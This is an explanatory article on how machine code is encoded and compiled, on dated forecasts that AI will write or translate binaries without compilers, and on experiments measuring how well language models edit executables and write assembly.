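# Timelines for AI to write reliable low-level code: what the forecasts rest on

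## Machine code, compilers and what "reliable" means

A processor runs machine code, a sequence of numbers that each encode one simple instruction, such as "put 56 in this register" or "jump back to the caller". Very few people write these numbers by hand. Programmers usually write source code in a language such as C or Rust, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code using fixed rules. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text, now write a good deal of that source code. Several people in the technology industry predict that the models will soon produce machine code directly, without readable source code or a compiler. Judging the dates they give requires first defining exactly what the model would write and what would make the result reliable.

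### From source to bytes

Take a C function that does nothing except return a number:

```
int threshold(void) { return 56; }
```

Turning this function into a file that runs takes several programs, although people often call the whole chain "the compiler". *Options Controlling the Kind of Output*, a page in the manual of the widely used free compiler GCC, lists up to four stages, always in this order: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. Preprocessing expands textual shorthand, which this function doesn't use.

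Compilation proper is the hard part. The compiler first converts the source into an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the program that is largely independent of any particular processor, and does much of its optimisation there. An option sets how hard it tries to make the output fast, from -O0 (not at all) to -O3 (strongly). In the IR of LLVM, a framework on which many compilers rest, the function looks like this:

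```
define i32 @threshold() {
  ret i32 56
}
```

The compiler then picks instructions for the target processor and writes them as assembly, which is machine code in text form, roughly one line per instruction. For AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm chips, two lines are enough:

```
mov w0, #56
ret
```

W0 is a register, a small storage slot inside the processor. By convention, the caller looks there for a function's return value, and `ret` jumps back to the address in another register, as the University of Jena's *Base Instructions* explains.

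Next the assembler converts each line into its number and puts the numbers in an object file. That file is usually incomplete, because a call to a function in another file has no address yet. One listing in *objdump d* (2023), taken from a start-up file for Linux on Arm, shows a call encoded as 94000000, with zeros where the distance to the target belongs. The linker combines the object files, fills in such gaps and writes the executable, which contains machine code, data and the headers the operating system needs to load them.

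A disassembler reverses the assembler's step by reading the bytes of a binary and printing them as assembly. It cannot recover comments or variable names, because the machine code does not contain them.

### One instruction, bit by bit

Every AArch64 instruction is 32 bits long, and `mov w0, #56` is encoded as 0x52800700. (The prefix 0x marks base 16, where each digit stands for four bits.) Here `mov` is an assembly-language alias for MOVZ, "move wide with zero", according to Arm's *MOV (wide immediate)*.

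Arm's *MOVZ* (2026) gives the instruction's layout. With bits numbered from 0 at the right, the register number is in bits 0 to 4 and the constant is in bits 5 to 20. Bits 21 and 22 hold an optional shift, and the remaining bits select the operation and its width. Because the constant starts at bit 5, its value is multiplied by 32, so 56 contributes 56 × 32 = 1,792, or 0x700. Register W0 has number 0 and contributes nothing. Adding the fixed part, 0x52800000, gives 0x52800700. For "return 84", the constant contributes 84 × 32 = 2,688, or 0xA80, so the instruction is 0x52800A80.

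The file stores the lowest byte of each word first, which reverses the order on the page:

```
return 56:   00 07 80 52
return 84:   80 0A 80 52
```

Two bytes change, but neither 56 (0x38) nor 84 (0x54) appears as a byte in either line, so a search of the file for the old constant would miss it. The byte order is also easy to get wrong, because a disassembler prints the word highest byte first, as 52800700. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gave language models this edit, among others, to make on small executables.

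The table starts from the correct word for "return 56" and flips a single bit each time. Some flips produce a related instruction, such as one that writes the inverse of the constant (Arm's *MOVN*) or one that overwrites 16 bits of the register and keeps the rest (Arm's *MOVK*).

| Bit flipped | Bytes in the file | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 00 07 80 52 | returns 56 |
| 5 | 20 07 80 52 | returns 57 |
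| 0 | 01 07 80 52 | puts 56 in register W1; the caller gets whatever W0 held before |
| 22 | 00 07 C0 52 | undefined instruction; the program normally crashes |
| 30 | 00 07 80 12 | becomes MOVN; returns −57 |
| 29 | 00 07 80 72 | becomes MOVK; replaces only the lower half of W0 |
| 31 | 00 07 80 D2 | becomes the 64-bit form; still returns 56 |

The crash is one of the better outcomes, because somebody notices it. The MOVK error is worse, because the function returns 56 whenever the old value in W0 was below 65,536 and a wrong number otherwise, so it could run correctly for months. A compiler rejects most typing errors in C, but five of the six bit flips here produce another valid instruction. Errors this small do occur in practice. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, ten of the 11 failures of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the compiler's version by a single bit.

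All of this holds for one instruction set, AArch64. An instruction set is the list of instructions that a family of processors understands. Intel and AMD processors use x86-64, where the same function is B8 38 00 00 00 C3. The constant appears directly as the byte 38, and changing it to 84 alters one byte. In other respects x86-64 is much harder. *sail-x86* (Ueyama and Shinagawa, 2026) counts 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual, treating each width and encoding as a separate instruction. An instruction can take up to 15 bytes, and the only way to find where it ends is to read it byte by byte. Replacing an instruction with a longer one shifts everything after it and breaks the jumps that cross it, while on AArch64 one instruction always fits in the place of another. RISC-V, a newer set that anyone may implement, has its own encodings too. Skill at editing AArch64 files is therefore only partial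 evidence of skill at editing x86-64 files.

### Four tasks under one phrase

"AI writes low-level code" can mean at least four different jobs, and the compiler has a different part in each.

The most radical approach is for the model to write the bytes without a compiler, which means doing all of the encoding described above itself. Researchers have barely studied this. Chacón Sartori compares nine earlier works on language models below the level of source code, and the model doesn't write the final bytes in any of them. Either a compiler or an assembler writes them, or the work produces no bytes.

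Programmers who write assembly leave the encoding to an assembler, which rejects misspelled instructions but not badly chosen ones. People still write assembly where speed matters. Ueyama and Shinagawa gathered 377,716 lines of handwritten x86-64 assembly from just seven programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, the encryption library OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. Writing routines for a particular kind of chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), belongs in the same category even when the language resembles C, because most of the difficulty is in fitting the code to the hardware.

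Operating systems, compilers and language runtimes are low-level in a looser sense. Programmers write them in C, Zig or Rust and manage memory and hardware directly, but a compiler still produces the machine code and catches many mistakes. If a model wrote an excellent operating system in Rust, that would be strong evidence of its programming ability but almost no evidence that it could produce machine code without a compiler.

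Binary translation converts a compiled program from one instruction set to another, such as from x86-64 to AArch64, without its source code. An unusual advantage of this task is that the original program still runs, so developers can always compare the translation with it.

### Fixed rules and sampled answers

A compiler given the same source, options and environment should produce the same bytes, but dates, file paths and language settings can leak into the output. To prevent this, the Reproducible Builds *Definitions* page requires that anyone be able to recreate bit-by-bit identical files from the same source code, build environment and instructions. Some projects now require this too. In May 2026 the Linux distribution Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software would stop new packages that fail this standard from moving towards release.

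A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for every possible next token (a short piece of text) at each step, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most probable token. Yet answers still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions.

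A difference in a late decimal place can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same effect from changing the number or version of the GPUs, with the worst cases in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These differences can affect whether the model solves a task. Chacón Sartori sent Claude Opus 5.5 each of ten prompts from one difficult family of edits six times, and for eight of the prompts some calls solved the task and others did not.

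Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable, and Thinking Machines describes how. Identical requests would then produce identical programs, but the model still would not have translation rules that anybody could inspect, and a slightly different request could still lead to a very different program.

A compiler's fixed rules can also be wrong. *IRFuzzer* (2024) found 74 confirmed bugs in the part of LLVM that generates machine code. Most were failed internal checks or missing instruction patterns, which tend to halt the compiler rather than put a bad instruction in its output, but compiled code still isn't guaranteed to be correct. When someone repairs a rule, every program compiled afterwards benefits, whereas machine code from a model has to be checked file by file. But a file does not change once the model has written it, so the model's unpredictability is tolerable if the check is good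 enough.

### Three grades of reliability

The weakest useful standard of reliability is that the code passes a set of tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, each task had between five and eight tests. Tests are easy to run and catch most gross errors, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The MOVK version of `threshold` would pass any number of tests if W0 always happened to hold a small number beforehand.

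A stricter standard is that the code matches a reference on every input. One routine in FFmpeg multiplies two values between 0 and 255, divides by 255 and rounds down. In a trial by Ueyama and Shinagawa, a language model proposed a shorter version that used a common trick for dividing by 255, but the trick rounds to the nearest whole number. For the inputs 128 and 1, the original gives 0 and the replacement gives 1. Almost any grey test image would have exposed the difference, but one in pure black and white would not, because the two versions agree whenever either input is 0 or 255.

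An equivalence check looks for an input on which two pieces of code differ. If it proves that none exists, they match on every input. In their main experiment, Ueyama and Shinagawa ran such checks on 789 rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, proving that 714 were equivalent to the original code and 41 were not. The rewrites were short sequences of instructions without jumps, far simpler than whole programs. Equivalence also shows that a rewrite is correct only if the original is, because an equivalent rewrite reproduces any bugs in the original.

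The strictest standard is a formal proof, which is a computer-checked mathematical argument that the code meets a specification. For `threshold`, the specification might be that W0 holds 56 when the function returns, whatever the registers held at the start, and the MOVK version would fail it. Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum has such proofs for real assembly routines. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes each proof as starting from stated conditions on registers and memory and showing that a specific sequence of Arm or x86 instructions ends in a state with the required mathematical property.

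Even then, people have to trust that the specification captures what they want. The proofs in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025), which extends this approach, also rely on the small core of the proof checker and on a formal description of what each instruction does. That description can be wrong. Ueyama and Shinagawa found an error in Intel's manual about what happens to the upper half of a register when an instruction shifts a value by zero places, and Intel corrected it in June 2026.

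Compilers can also be proved correct. *Metamath Zero* (2019) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler for a subset of C with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source. Someone still has to show that the source does what it is meant to do.

Most software in daily use, including most of what GCC and LLVM compile, relies on tests rather than proofs. Hardly any human-written program has been proved correct, so it would be odd to demand a proof for every AI-written one. But other people can read, question and repair the source code of a human-written program, and a program that exists only as machine code loses most of that protection. It would therefore be less trustworthy than a program compiled from source that passed the same tests.

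## What has been forecast, by whom and for when

Forecasts about AI and code tend to come from staff meetings, podcasts and social media posts, and news sites change the wording as they repeat them. The exact wording matters because models could write nearly all source code by 2030 and every compiler could still be in use. Elon Musk and the chip entrepreneur Tapa Ghosh have made dated forecasts about machine code. Kevin Scott of Microsoft and the programmer Simon Willison have made broader forecasts about source code.

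### Musk: binaries by the end of 2026

Musk told staff at his AI company xAI on 11 February 2026 that "maybe even by the end of this year" people would stop bothering to code, because "the AI just creates the binary directly". He said that AI can make "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler", and that traditional coding was an intermediate step that would "probably" be unnecessary by the end of the year. The remarks come about ten minutes into an edited recording of the meeting, transcribed in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) gives the date of the meeting, which Musk made public on X.

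NDTV printed almost the same words, so the quotation is reliable. But NDTV's summary drops the "maybe" and says Musk predicts that coding will be obsolete this year. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, a critique of the idea by engrlog, also quotes him without the "maybe". If "probably" means a chance of about 60%, forecasts like this should fail about four times in ten, so a miss would be little evidence against Musk's judgement. It would still leave everyone else without a reason to expect the change soon.

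The remark contains several claims that could come true separately. One is that a model can produce a working executable without a compiler. This is already partly true for very small files, since the models in Chacón Sartori's experiment edited the bytes of executables directly and often got them right. Another is that such files run much faster than the output of "any compiler", which is hard to achieve because that includes GCC and LLVM at their strongest optimisation levels. The boldest claim is that programmers will no longer need source code.

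That last claim is clearly false in early December 2026, with less than four weeks to go. On 3 August, Musk himself still described it as something to come. Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026) reported him as saying that source code was about to become like assembly language and that the next step was to drop it and have AI generate efficient binaries. He gave no deadline this time. In November the Chinese technology site 快科技 observed that AI still writes code in high-level languages and cannot yet do what Musk described.

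xAI's own products point the same way. In the February remark Musk also expected Grok's coding model to be state of the art within two to three months. Three months later the company released its first coding agent, Grok Build, to paying subscribers in an early test version, which Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) presented as an attempt to catch up. In August Musk's rocket company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, for $60 billion. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to anonymous insiders whose account Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays from the news site The Information. The purchase doesn't show that Musk has given up on binaries, because Cursor's engineers and data could help with those too. But it was a very large bet on a company whose business is source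 code.

A demonstration before the new year is still possible. If a model wrote one fast executable from a description, Musk's supporters could fairly say it met the weakest reading of his forecast, but it would not make source code unnecessary.

### Ghosh: translation that makes instruction sets unimportant

Ghosh's forecast is more modest and gives AI much more time. 快科技's *冲击x86/ARM护城河5年内AI将直接翻译二进制代码* (2026), published on 16 November, paraphrases Ghosh as expecting that within five years AI will be good enough to translate between binaries, so that differences between processor architectures may no longer matter much. Counted from publication, the deadline is November 2031. The forecast is about binary translation, so it could come true even if people never stop writing and compiling source code.

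快科技 treats the two forecasts as one and describes both men as expecting AI to write binaries that instruction sets no longer restrict. Taken literally, that is impossible, because all machine code belongs to some instruction set. But good translation could remove customers' reason to care which instruction set a chip uses. The article explains that this would matter commercially because x86 has accumulated more than 40 years of software that still runs on new chips, which makes it hard for customers to leave. If AI could move any program to Arm and back, this advantage would shrink.

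Rule-based translators already do some of this. Apple's Rosetta 2 has let Arm-based Macs run programs compiled for Intel processors since 2020. AI would add something new only if it could translate programs that existing tools cannot handle, or make the results faster or more dependable. The paraphrase of Ghosh's forecast doesn't specify which.

Instruction sets still matter a great deal to at least one chip designer, IBM. In August 2026 the company announced a processor whose cores run both Arm programs and programs for its own mainframes. IBM built 2,792 Arm instructions into the hardware instead of relying on translation, according to a report quoted by Holwerda (2026) in *IBM announces dual-ISA processor*. Arm software can therefore run unmodified. Processor designs take years, so IBM must have made this choice when AI was much weaker, which makes it poor evidence about 2031. It does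 show an advantage of hardware support over translation, since a bank that buys such a machine gets native speed and has no translated program to check.

Ghosh knows hardware, but his company, Volantis, doesn't specialise in translating software. He founded it with Roy Meade in 2022. It planned to take orders for "photonic motherboards", which use light to carry data, from early 2026, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Volantis Snags US$9 Million for Photonic Interconnects*. In October 2026 it raised another $88 million. Photonics Online's *Volantis Raises $88M Series A To Demolish The AI Memory Wall* describes its product as a system for AI inference (running trained models), and Stanciuc (2026), in *Volantis raises $88M for a photonic memory layer built for AI inference*, describes a memory layer that uses lasers. Volantis would benefit if people used AI for more kinds of work, including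 translating software. That is a reason to want Ghosh's evidence, which the article doesn't give, but it doesn't justify dismissing his forecast.

### Scott, Willison and other broad forecasts

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted on the podcast 20VC that AI would generate 95% of code within five years. Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says* (2025) reported this in early April 2025, which puts the deadline in spring 2030. Scott said "Authorship is still going to be human", with developers describing what they want instead of typing code, and he did not expect AI to take over software engineering. He also said that AI systems at the time had poor memory, which he expected to improve within a year.

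By "code" Scott evidently meant source code, since compilers have generated nearly all machine code for decades. The percentage is harder to interpret. One Slashdot reader asked whether it referred to useful code or just lines, and another pointed out that a model could reach 95% by writing bloated programs. If people write 5,000 lines of a project and a model writes 95,000, the model's share is 95%. If a better model did the same work in 20,000 lines, its share would drop to 80%, although the division of labour would be the same. A third reader described a similar reduction in practice, replacing a date-formatting function of more than 20 lines with a single line.

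Willison, who writes a widely read blog about language models, gave his predictions in January 2026 on the podcast Oxide and Friends. He expected that within one year it would become undeniable that language models write good code, sandboxing (running untrusted code where it can do no harm) would be solved, and there would be a serious security disaster involving coding agents. Within three years, he predicted, somebody would build a new web browser mainly with AI assistance and nobody would be surprised. He expected typing code by hand to be as obsolete as punched cards within six years.

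The browser is the only item on that list close to low-level code, because browser engines manage memory directly and have to be fast. The browser forecast may also prove too cautious. Later in January Cursor published a rough but working browser engine, written in Rust by its agents, though it was far from ready for everyday use. The one-year predictions fall due in January 2027. On code quality, opinion has moved towards Willison's view, even among people who had resisted it, though whether the point is "undeniable" still depends on whom you ask. At the xAI meeting an engineer who used to complain about coding models said they now produced "good, decent quality code" that still needed review.

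Some forecasts mention low-level work without giving a date. Just before Musk's remark, another xAI engineer advised anyone writing a kernel or a compiler to consider "whether it's still worth it", and to join the company and automate the job. This was more a recruitment pitch than a prediction, and the engineer didn't specify whether "kernel" meant a routine tuned for a graphics processor, as it often does at an AI company, or the core of an operating system.

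Thorsten Ball, a programmer who works on the coding agent Amp, gives an example closer to firmware, the software built into devices. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, published in September 2026, Ball (2026) describes models writing 900 lines of C for an Arduino, a small circuit board for controlling electronics. The program compiled without an error and ran perfectly on the device. Ball expects 900 lines to be "nothing" in future, and the craft of writing code to disappear. The example is encouraging for systems programming, but it is one success that Ball chose to report, and the models had a compiler to catch mistakes and produce the machine code.

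On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. That includes writing executables, so this is his second deadline for that task. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, doubts the forecast and notes that a similar one Musk made in 2024 failed.

### What would settle each forecast

Few of these forecasts have a resolution criterion, which is the observation that would show whether a forecast came true. The criterion has to be specific enough that people with different views about AI would agree on the result.

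| Forecast | Due | Low-level task | Can it be settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, February 2026: AI creates binaries directly and beats any compiler | End of 2026 | Writing bytes without a compiler | Only the claim that coding becomes unnecessary, which is failing |
| Musk, August 2026: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | All four | One clear failure would refute it; nothing could fully confirm it |
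| Willison: a new browser built mainly with AI | January 2029 | Systems code, with a compiler | Yes, apart from "mainly" |
| Scott: AI generates 95% of code | Spring 2030 | None in particular | Not without a rule for counting |
| Ghosh: AI translates binaries and instruction sets matter little | November 2031 | Binary translation | The translation part, once speed and error limits are set |
| Willison: typing code by hand goes the way of punched cards | January 2032 | None in particular | Roughly, by surveying programmers |
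| xAI engineer: kernels and compilers may not be worth writing | None | Assembly-like routines or systems code | No |
| Musk, August 2026: source code becomes like assembly | None | Writing bytes without a compiler | No |
| Ball: the craft of writing code disappears | None | Systems code, with a compiler | No |

Better tests of these forecasts would not be hard to design. For Musk's, a referee could give a model 100 unpublished program descriptions and no access to a compiler or an assembler. The referee would count how many of its executables pass hidden tests, and time them against C versions compiled by GCC and LLVM at -O3. A fair test would also let the model run its programs and try again, as a human programmer would. A test of Ghosh's forecast could use commercial x86-64 applications whose source the translator never sees, and limit how much slower the Arm versions may run.

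Whether instruction sets "stop mattering" is harder to judge, because they could lose importance for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies might recompile their software for Arm, or more of them might follow IBM and put two instruction sets in one chip. A sharp fall in x86 sales by 2031 would therefore not show that Ghosh was right.

### The assumptions underneath

Scott and Willison mostly assume that recent progress will continue. Models already write source code, and both men expect them to write more of it. Musk's forecast also depends on continued progress, as well as on skill at source code carrying over to machine code, a real benefit from removing the compiler, and somebody being able to check the result. Ghosh shares all of these assumptions except the one about the compiler. So if Scott is right in 2030, that will be only weak evidence for Musk's idea.

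The speakers at the xAI meeting passed quickly over whether skill with source code carries over to binaries. The engineers who spoke before Musk described models that write and debug source code and test changes to the company's training system, and Musk then moved straight to binaries. He may be right that a strong enough model can learn any notation, but machine code tolerates far fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets each instruction wrong with some small, fixed probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a program of *n* instructions has no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of writing a flawless program of 1,000 instructions, the model can make no more than about one error per 9,500 instructions. For a million instructions, an ordinary size for a desktop application, the limit is about one in 9.5 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors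 cluster and some are harmless. Still, success on a tiny executable is weak evidence that a model can write a large one, unless it can find and fix its own mistakes.

Musk says the benefit is speed. Ball was not responding to Musk, but argues in a list of predictions that in 99% of software it makes no difference that somebody could have written a faster algorithm. If that is right, faster binaries would be valuable in only a few programs, such as video encoders and databases, and most developers would have little reason to give up their source code for them. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit suggests that readable code could instead disappear as a side effect of training models to optimise. Ghosh's case for translation depends on neither argument, because translation is useful whenever somebody wants to run an old program on a new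 chip and no longer has its source.

The forecasters disagree most about checking the code, though they rarely discuss it. Musk imagines asking for an "optimized binary for this particular outcome", which assumes there is a way to tell whether the binary achieves that outcome and does nothing else. Ball thinks code review is already dead and that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, might also die out because models will make so few mistakes. Many people who responded to Musk's August remark feared instead that knowledge of how programs work would be lost and that controlling AI would become impossible, according to GRYOnline.pl's *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI*.

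xAI's own coding agent gives a small example of what they have in mind. After the company published the source code of Grok Build in July, Willison (2026) looked through it with the help of another company's agent. He found remnants of code that had once uploaded users' material to Google's cloud storage, and a function that now always returned an "unavailable" error in place of an upload. An expert with a disassembler might have found the same thing in the executable, and AI may make such searches much easier. But it took Willison a casual look, because the files and functions had names like "upload". Ghosh's kind of translation avoids part of the problem, since the original program is there for comparison, although any unwanted behaviour in the original would come across too.

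The remaining assumption is that progress will continue at its recent pace. One of the xAI engineers spoke of an "exponential takeoff", and Ball's remark about 900 lines relies on the same expectation, but neither gave numbers. The researchers who model dates for a "superhuman coder" do put numbers on the trend, so others can check them. Five years of rapid progress could plausibly achieve much of what Ghosh forecast. But Musk allowed less than eleven months for a change that would have required new skills, new ways of checking programs and a reason for millions of programmers to switch. Steady progress alone was unlikely to deliver all of that in time.

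## Writing, editing and translating machine code without a compiler

Musk and Ghosh both assume that a model's skill with source code carries over to machine code. This isn't obvious, because a person can write excellent C for years without learning how a single instruction is encoded, and the same might be true of a model. In the most direct test so far, which Chacón Sartori ran in November 2026, six models edited the bits of small executables. Other researchers have had models, mostly older ones, write assembly or translate compiled programs.

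### Editing executables bit by bit

Each of the 100 tasks in Chacón Sartori's experiment uses a C program of 10 to 15 lines, compiled with GCC for AArch64 at -O1, a light optimisation level. Without function names, the files are about 1.5 kilobytes long. The model received the whole file as bits, about 13,700 characters, and a request of one or two sentences to change the program's behaviour. It had no tools and one attempt. It had to answer with a list of replacements, each pairing a byte sequence that occurs exactly once in the file with a new sequence of the same length. A script applied the replacements and ran hidden tests of both the requested change and the behaviour that should stay the same.

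Thirty tasks change a value, such as a threshold or a message. Another 35 change a decision, such as turning `n >= 20` into `n > 20`, and 35 add logic, such as a guard against division by zero. Making one of these changes in the source and recompiling alters 1 to 49 bytes of the file. Each model attempted each task ten times, once with each version of the prompt. The versions gave five amounts of source information, from none to the exact source change, each with and without a disassembler listing. That makes 1,000 runs per model and 6,000 in total.

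| Model | Solved from bits only (of 500) | Solved with listing (of 500) | Mean output in tokens, bits only | Mean output in tokens, with listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 | 498 | 1,363 | 1,058 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 | 490 | 42,985 | 7,240 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 190 | 3,260 | 6,500 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 112 | 20,171 | 12,952 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 | 142 | 54,792 | 42,575 |
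| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 | 90 | 30,104 | 26,761 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98% of its runs from the bits alone. It solved 94 of the 100 runs in which the prompt contained neither source information nor a listing, which would be the most relevant runs if source code disappeared. So at least one model can work at the machine level when the file is small enough, at a cost of about 5.5 cents per solved task.

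In about half of its successful edits to instructions, the model changed fewer bytes than recompiling would have, so it wasn't simply reproducing a compiler's output. One such edit put a new check in place of the instruction that sets the frame pointer, a register that debuggers use to trace which function called which. The edited program passed the hidden tests, but those tests didn't cover debugging, so the edit might not be acceptable in a real product.

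The gap between the models is very large, and part of it may be due to age, since gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B came out in 2025. The study included no model from Google and only an open model from OpenAI, so we can't tell from it whether Claude Opus 5.5 is unusual among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Reading the bits and writing the change

One of the two bottlenecks Chacón Sartori distinguishes is decoding, which means working out what instructions the bits represent. Giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a disassembler listing raised its success rate from 48% to 98%, so decoding caused nearly all of its failures. In one task, the model had to make a program return the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller, which requires changing a single byte. It wrote 3,730 tokens with the listing and 49,516 with only the bits. In the longer output, the three instructions that mattered first appeared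 82% of the way through.

Most of DeepSeek's failures without the listing came from running out of output tokens. In 254 of its 500 runs, it reached the 60,000-token limit before answering, and it solved 238 of the remaining 246. A higher limit would probably have raised its score, but there is little reason to pay for more tokens when a disassembler decodes machine code almost instantly. With the listing, DeepSeek's cost per solved task fell from 11 cents to 1.2 cents.

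A listing also replaces long strings of binary digits with shorter text, which might help by itself. To check this, Chacón Sartori repeated 200 of Claude Opus 5.5's runs with the file written in base 16 and no listing. The model solved 194, compared with 191 with binary and 200 with the listing. For this model, the instructions in the listing seem to help more than the shorter notation. The check did not cover the other five models.

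The other bottleneck is producing a correct edit once the model has a listing of the instructions. Even then, four models solved at most 38% of their runs. They were especially bad at adding logic. None solved more than 11 of the 175 runs that required it, while DeepSeek solved 171 and Claude solved all 175.

Of the experiment's 3,519 failed runs, only 548 produced an edited file that then failed a test. The rest never reached the tests because the model ran out of tokens, gave no edit or asked for a replacement that the script could not apply.

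One common reason was byte order. The listing shows an instruction's bytes in the opposite order to the file, so a model that copies from it searches for a sequence that isn't there. The six models made this mistake 228 times with the listing and 14 times without it, so although the listing solved one problem, it made this one much more common. A simple program that detects the mistake and reverses the bytes would have made 65 of the 242 edits succeed, but the four weaker models would still have been far behind.

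Weaker models did much better when they could avoid changing instructions. Working from the bits alone, gpt-oss-120b solved 63 of 75 runs that required changing only a text or a table entry, but only 26 of 425 runs where the compiler would have changed instructions. In 20 of those 26, it found a solution that left the instructions alone. For example, if a program printed one message when a test succeeded and another when it failed, a model could reverse the result by swapping the two messages. That is a legitimate solution in a tiny program, but in a larger one, other code might use the same messages, and the swap would break it.

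### Errors of a single bit

Claude Opus 5.5 failed 11 of 1,000 runs, and eight of the failures came from one family of tasks. A typical request in that family is to change a program that rejects numbers above 65 so that it also rejects numbers below 16. A compiler can combine the two checks into one comparison. The compiled code subtracts 16 and checks whether the result is above 49, using an unsigned comparison, which treats every bit pattern as zero or a positive number. For an input of 10, the subtraction gives −6. As an unsigned 32-bit number, the same bits mean 4,294,967,290, which is above 49, so the program rejects the input.

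Claude wrote the subtraction and the new constant correctly but kept the signed comparison from the original program. The subtraction turns 10 into −6, which is not above 49, so the edited program wrongly accepts 10. An unsigned comparison would have rejected it, and the two comparisons differ by one bit in the file.

When Chacón Sartori repeated these prompts, the model answered 17 of 60 calls correctly, and all 43 failures kept the signed comparison, so the error was systematic. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped much, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones for eight of the ten prompts. When shown the disassembled instructions, the model solved every task in the family. A test with an input below 16 would also have exposed the mistake, and an agent that could run such a test might well have corrected it.

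In two other failures, the register was wrong, again by one bit. In the last failure, the model tried to replace a sequence beginning with 12 identical instructions that do nothing, but the file contained 13.

### What small files leave out

These results are for editing existing programs, which is much easier than writing a program from nothing. The original file already contains correct headers, start-up code and helper functions, and each request corresponds to one changed line of source. For comparison, Chacón Sartori cites research by Li and Paxson that found a median of 7 changed lines in security fixes and 16 in other bug fixes.

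The fixed file length also removes the difficulty of finding space for new code. In 34 of the 35 tasks that add logic, the compiler's version puts part of the new code into unused padding after the function. That padding exists because a GCC option makes every function start at a multiple of 64 bytes. Without enough padding, an editor has to put the new code elsewhere in the file, add jumps to it and back, and calculate both distances correctly. On x86-64, where instructions vary in length, even replacing one instruction can require this.

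Size is the most obvious limit. Claude's prompts averaged 6,661 tokens for a file of about 1,500 bytes, so a one-megabyte program in the same format would need more than four million tokens. In practice a tool would show the model only the relevant function. But finding that function in a large program without names is hard, and the experiment barely tests it. A 2% failure rate per edit also makes at least one failure likely when a program needs many edits.

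The experiment, however, withheld the tools and feedback that make coding agents effective. A real agent could run a disassembler, execute the edited file, look at the result and try again. The strongest models are probably already useful for small patches to programs whose source code is missing. The experiment gives little evidence about whether they could write a large application as machine code.

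### Writing assembly from source code

Two studies from November 2025 tested models on a task closer to a compiler's job. The models had to write whole functions in assembly, which an assembler then converted to machine code.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate 20 C functions into assembly and collected 200 answers for each function. The set, called CompilerEval, includes matrix multiplication, image rotation and audio filters. The best of their four main models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, produced correct assembly 28% of the time for x86, 32% for RISC-V and 35% for Arm. The researchers attribute the lower x86 score to that architecture's more complex instructions.

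Zhang and colleagues counted 18,375 errors across the four models, and 16,159 of them came up before the program could run. The largest group, 7,269, involved faulty instructions. Models also used registers in ways the processor doesn't allow and defined the same label twice. Programs that ran and gave a wrong result accounted for only 622 errors.

This is evidence against removing the assembler along with the compiler. In these tests, the tools rejected most mistakes with a message that a model could use to correct itself. If the model wrote raw bytes, the same confusion could produce a valid but wrong instruction that goes unnoticed.

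Adding advice about common errors to the prompt raised success rates by an average of 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did 5 points better than GPT-4o, and more than 30 points better on some functions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how fast the resulting programs ran.

*QiMeng-NeuComBack* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) started from LLVM IR, which is closer to assembly than C is. Its harder set contains 151 programs from a suite that tests how well compilers use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. After a first attempt, the models had up to two rounds to fix errors.

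| Model | Correct x86-64 assembly (of 151) | Correct and faster than Clang -O3 (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 33 |
| o3-mini | 32 | 8 |
| o1 | 30 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 |

Clang is LLVM's compiler for C, and beating it at -O3 on 22% of the programs is impressive. In one program, which looks for the first number in a list that meets a condition, Clang's version checks one number at a time, while the model's version checks four at once. But the programs are short loops chosen because they leave room for optimisation, and DeepSeek-R1 got more than half of them wrong, an error rate that would make a compiler useless.

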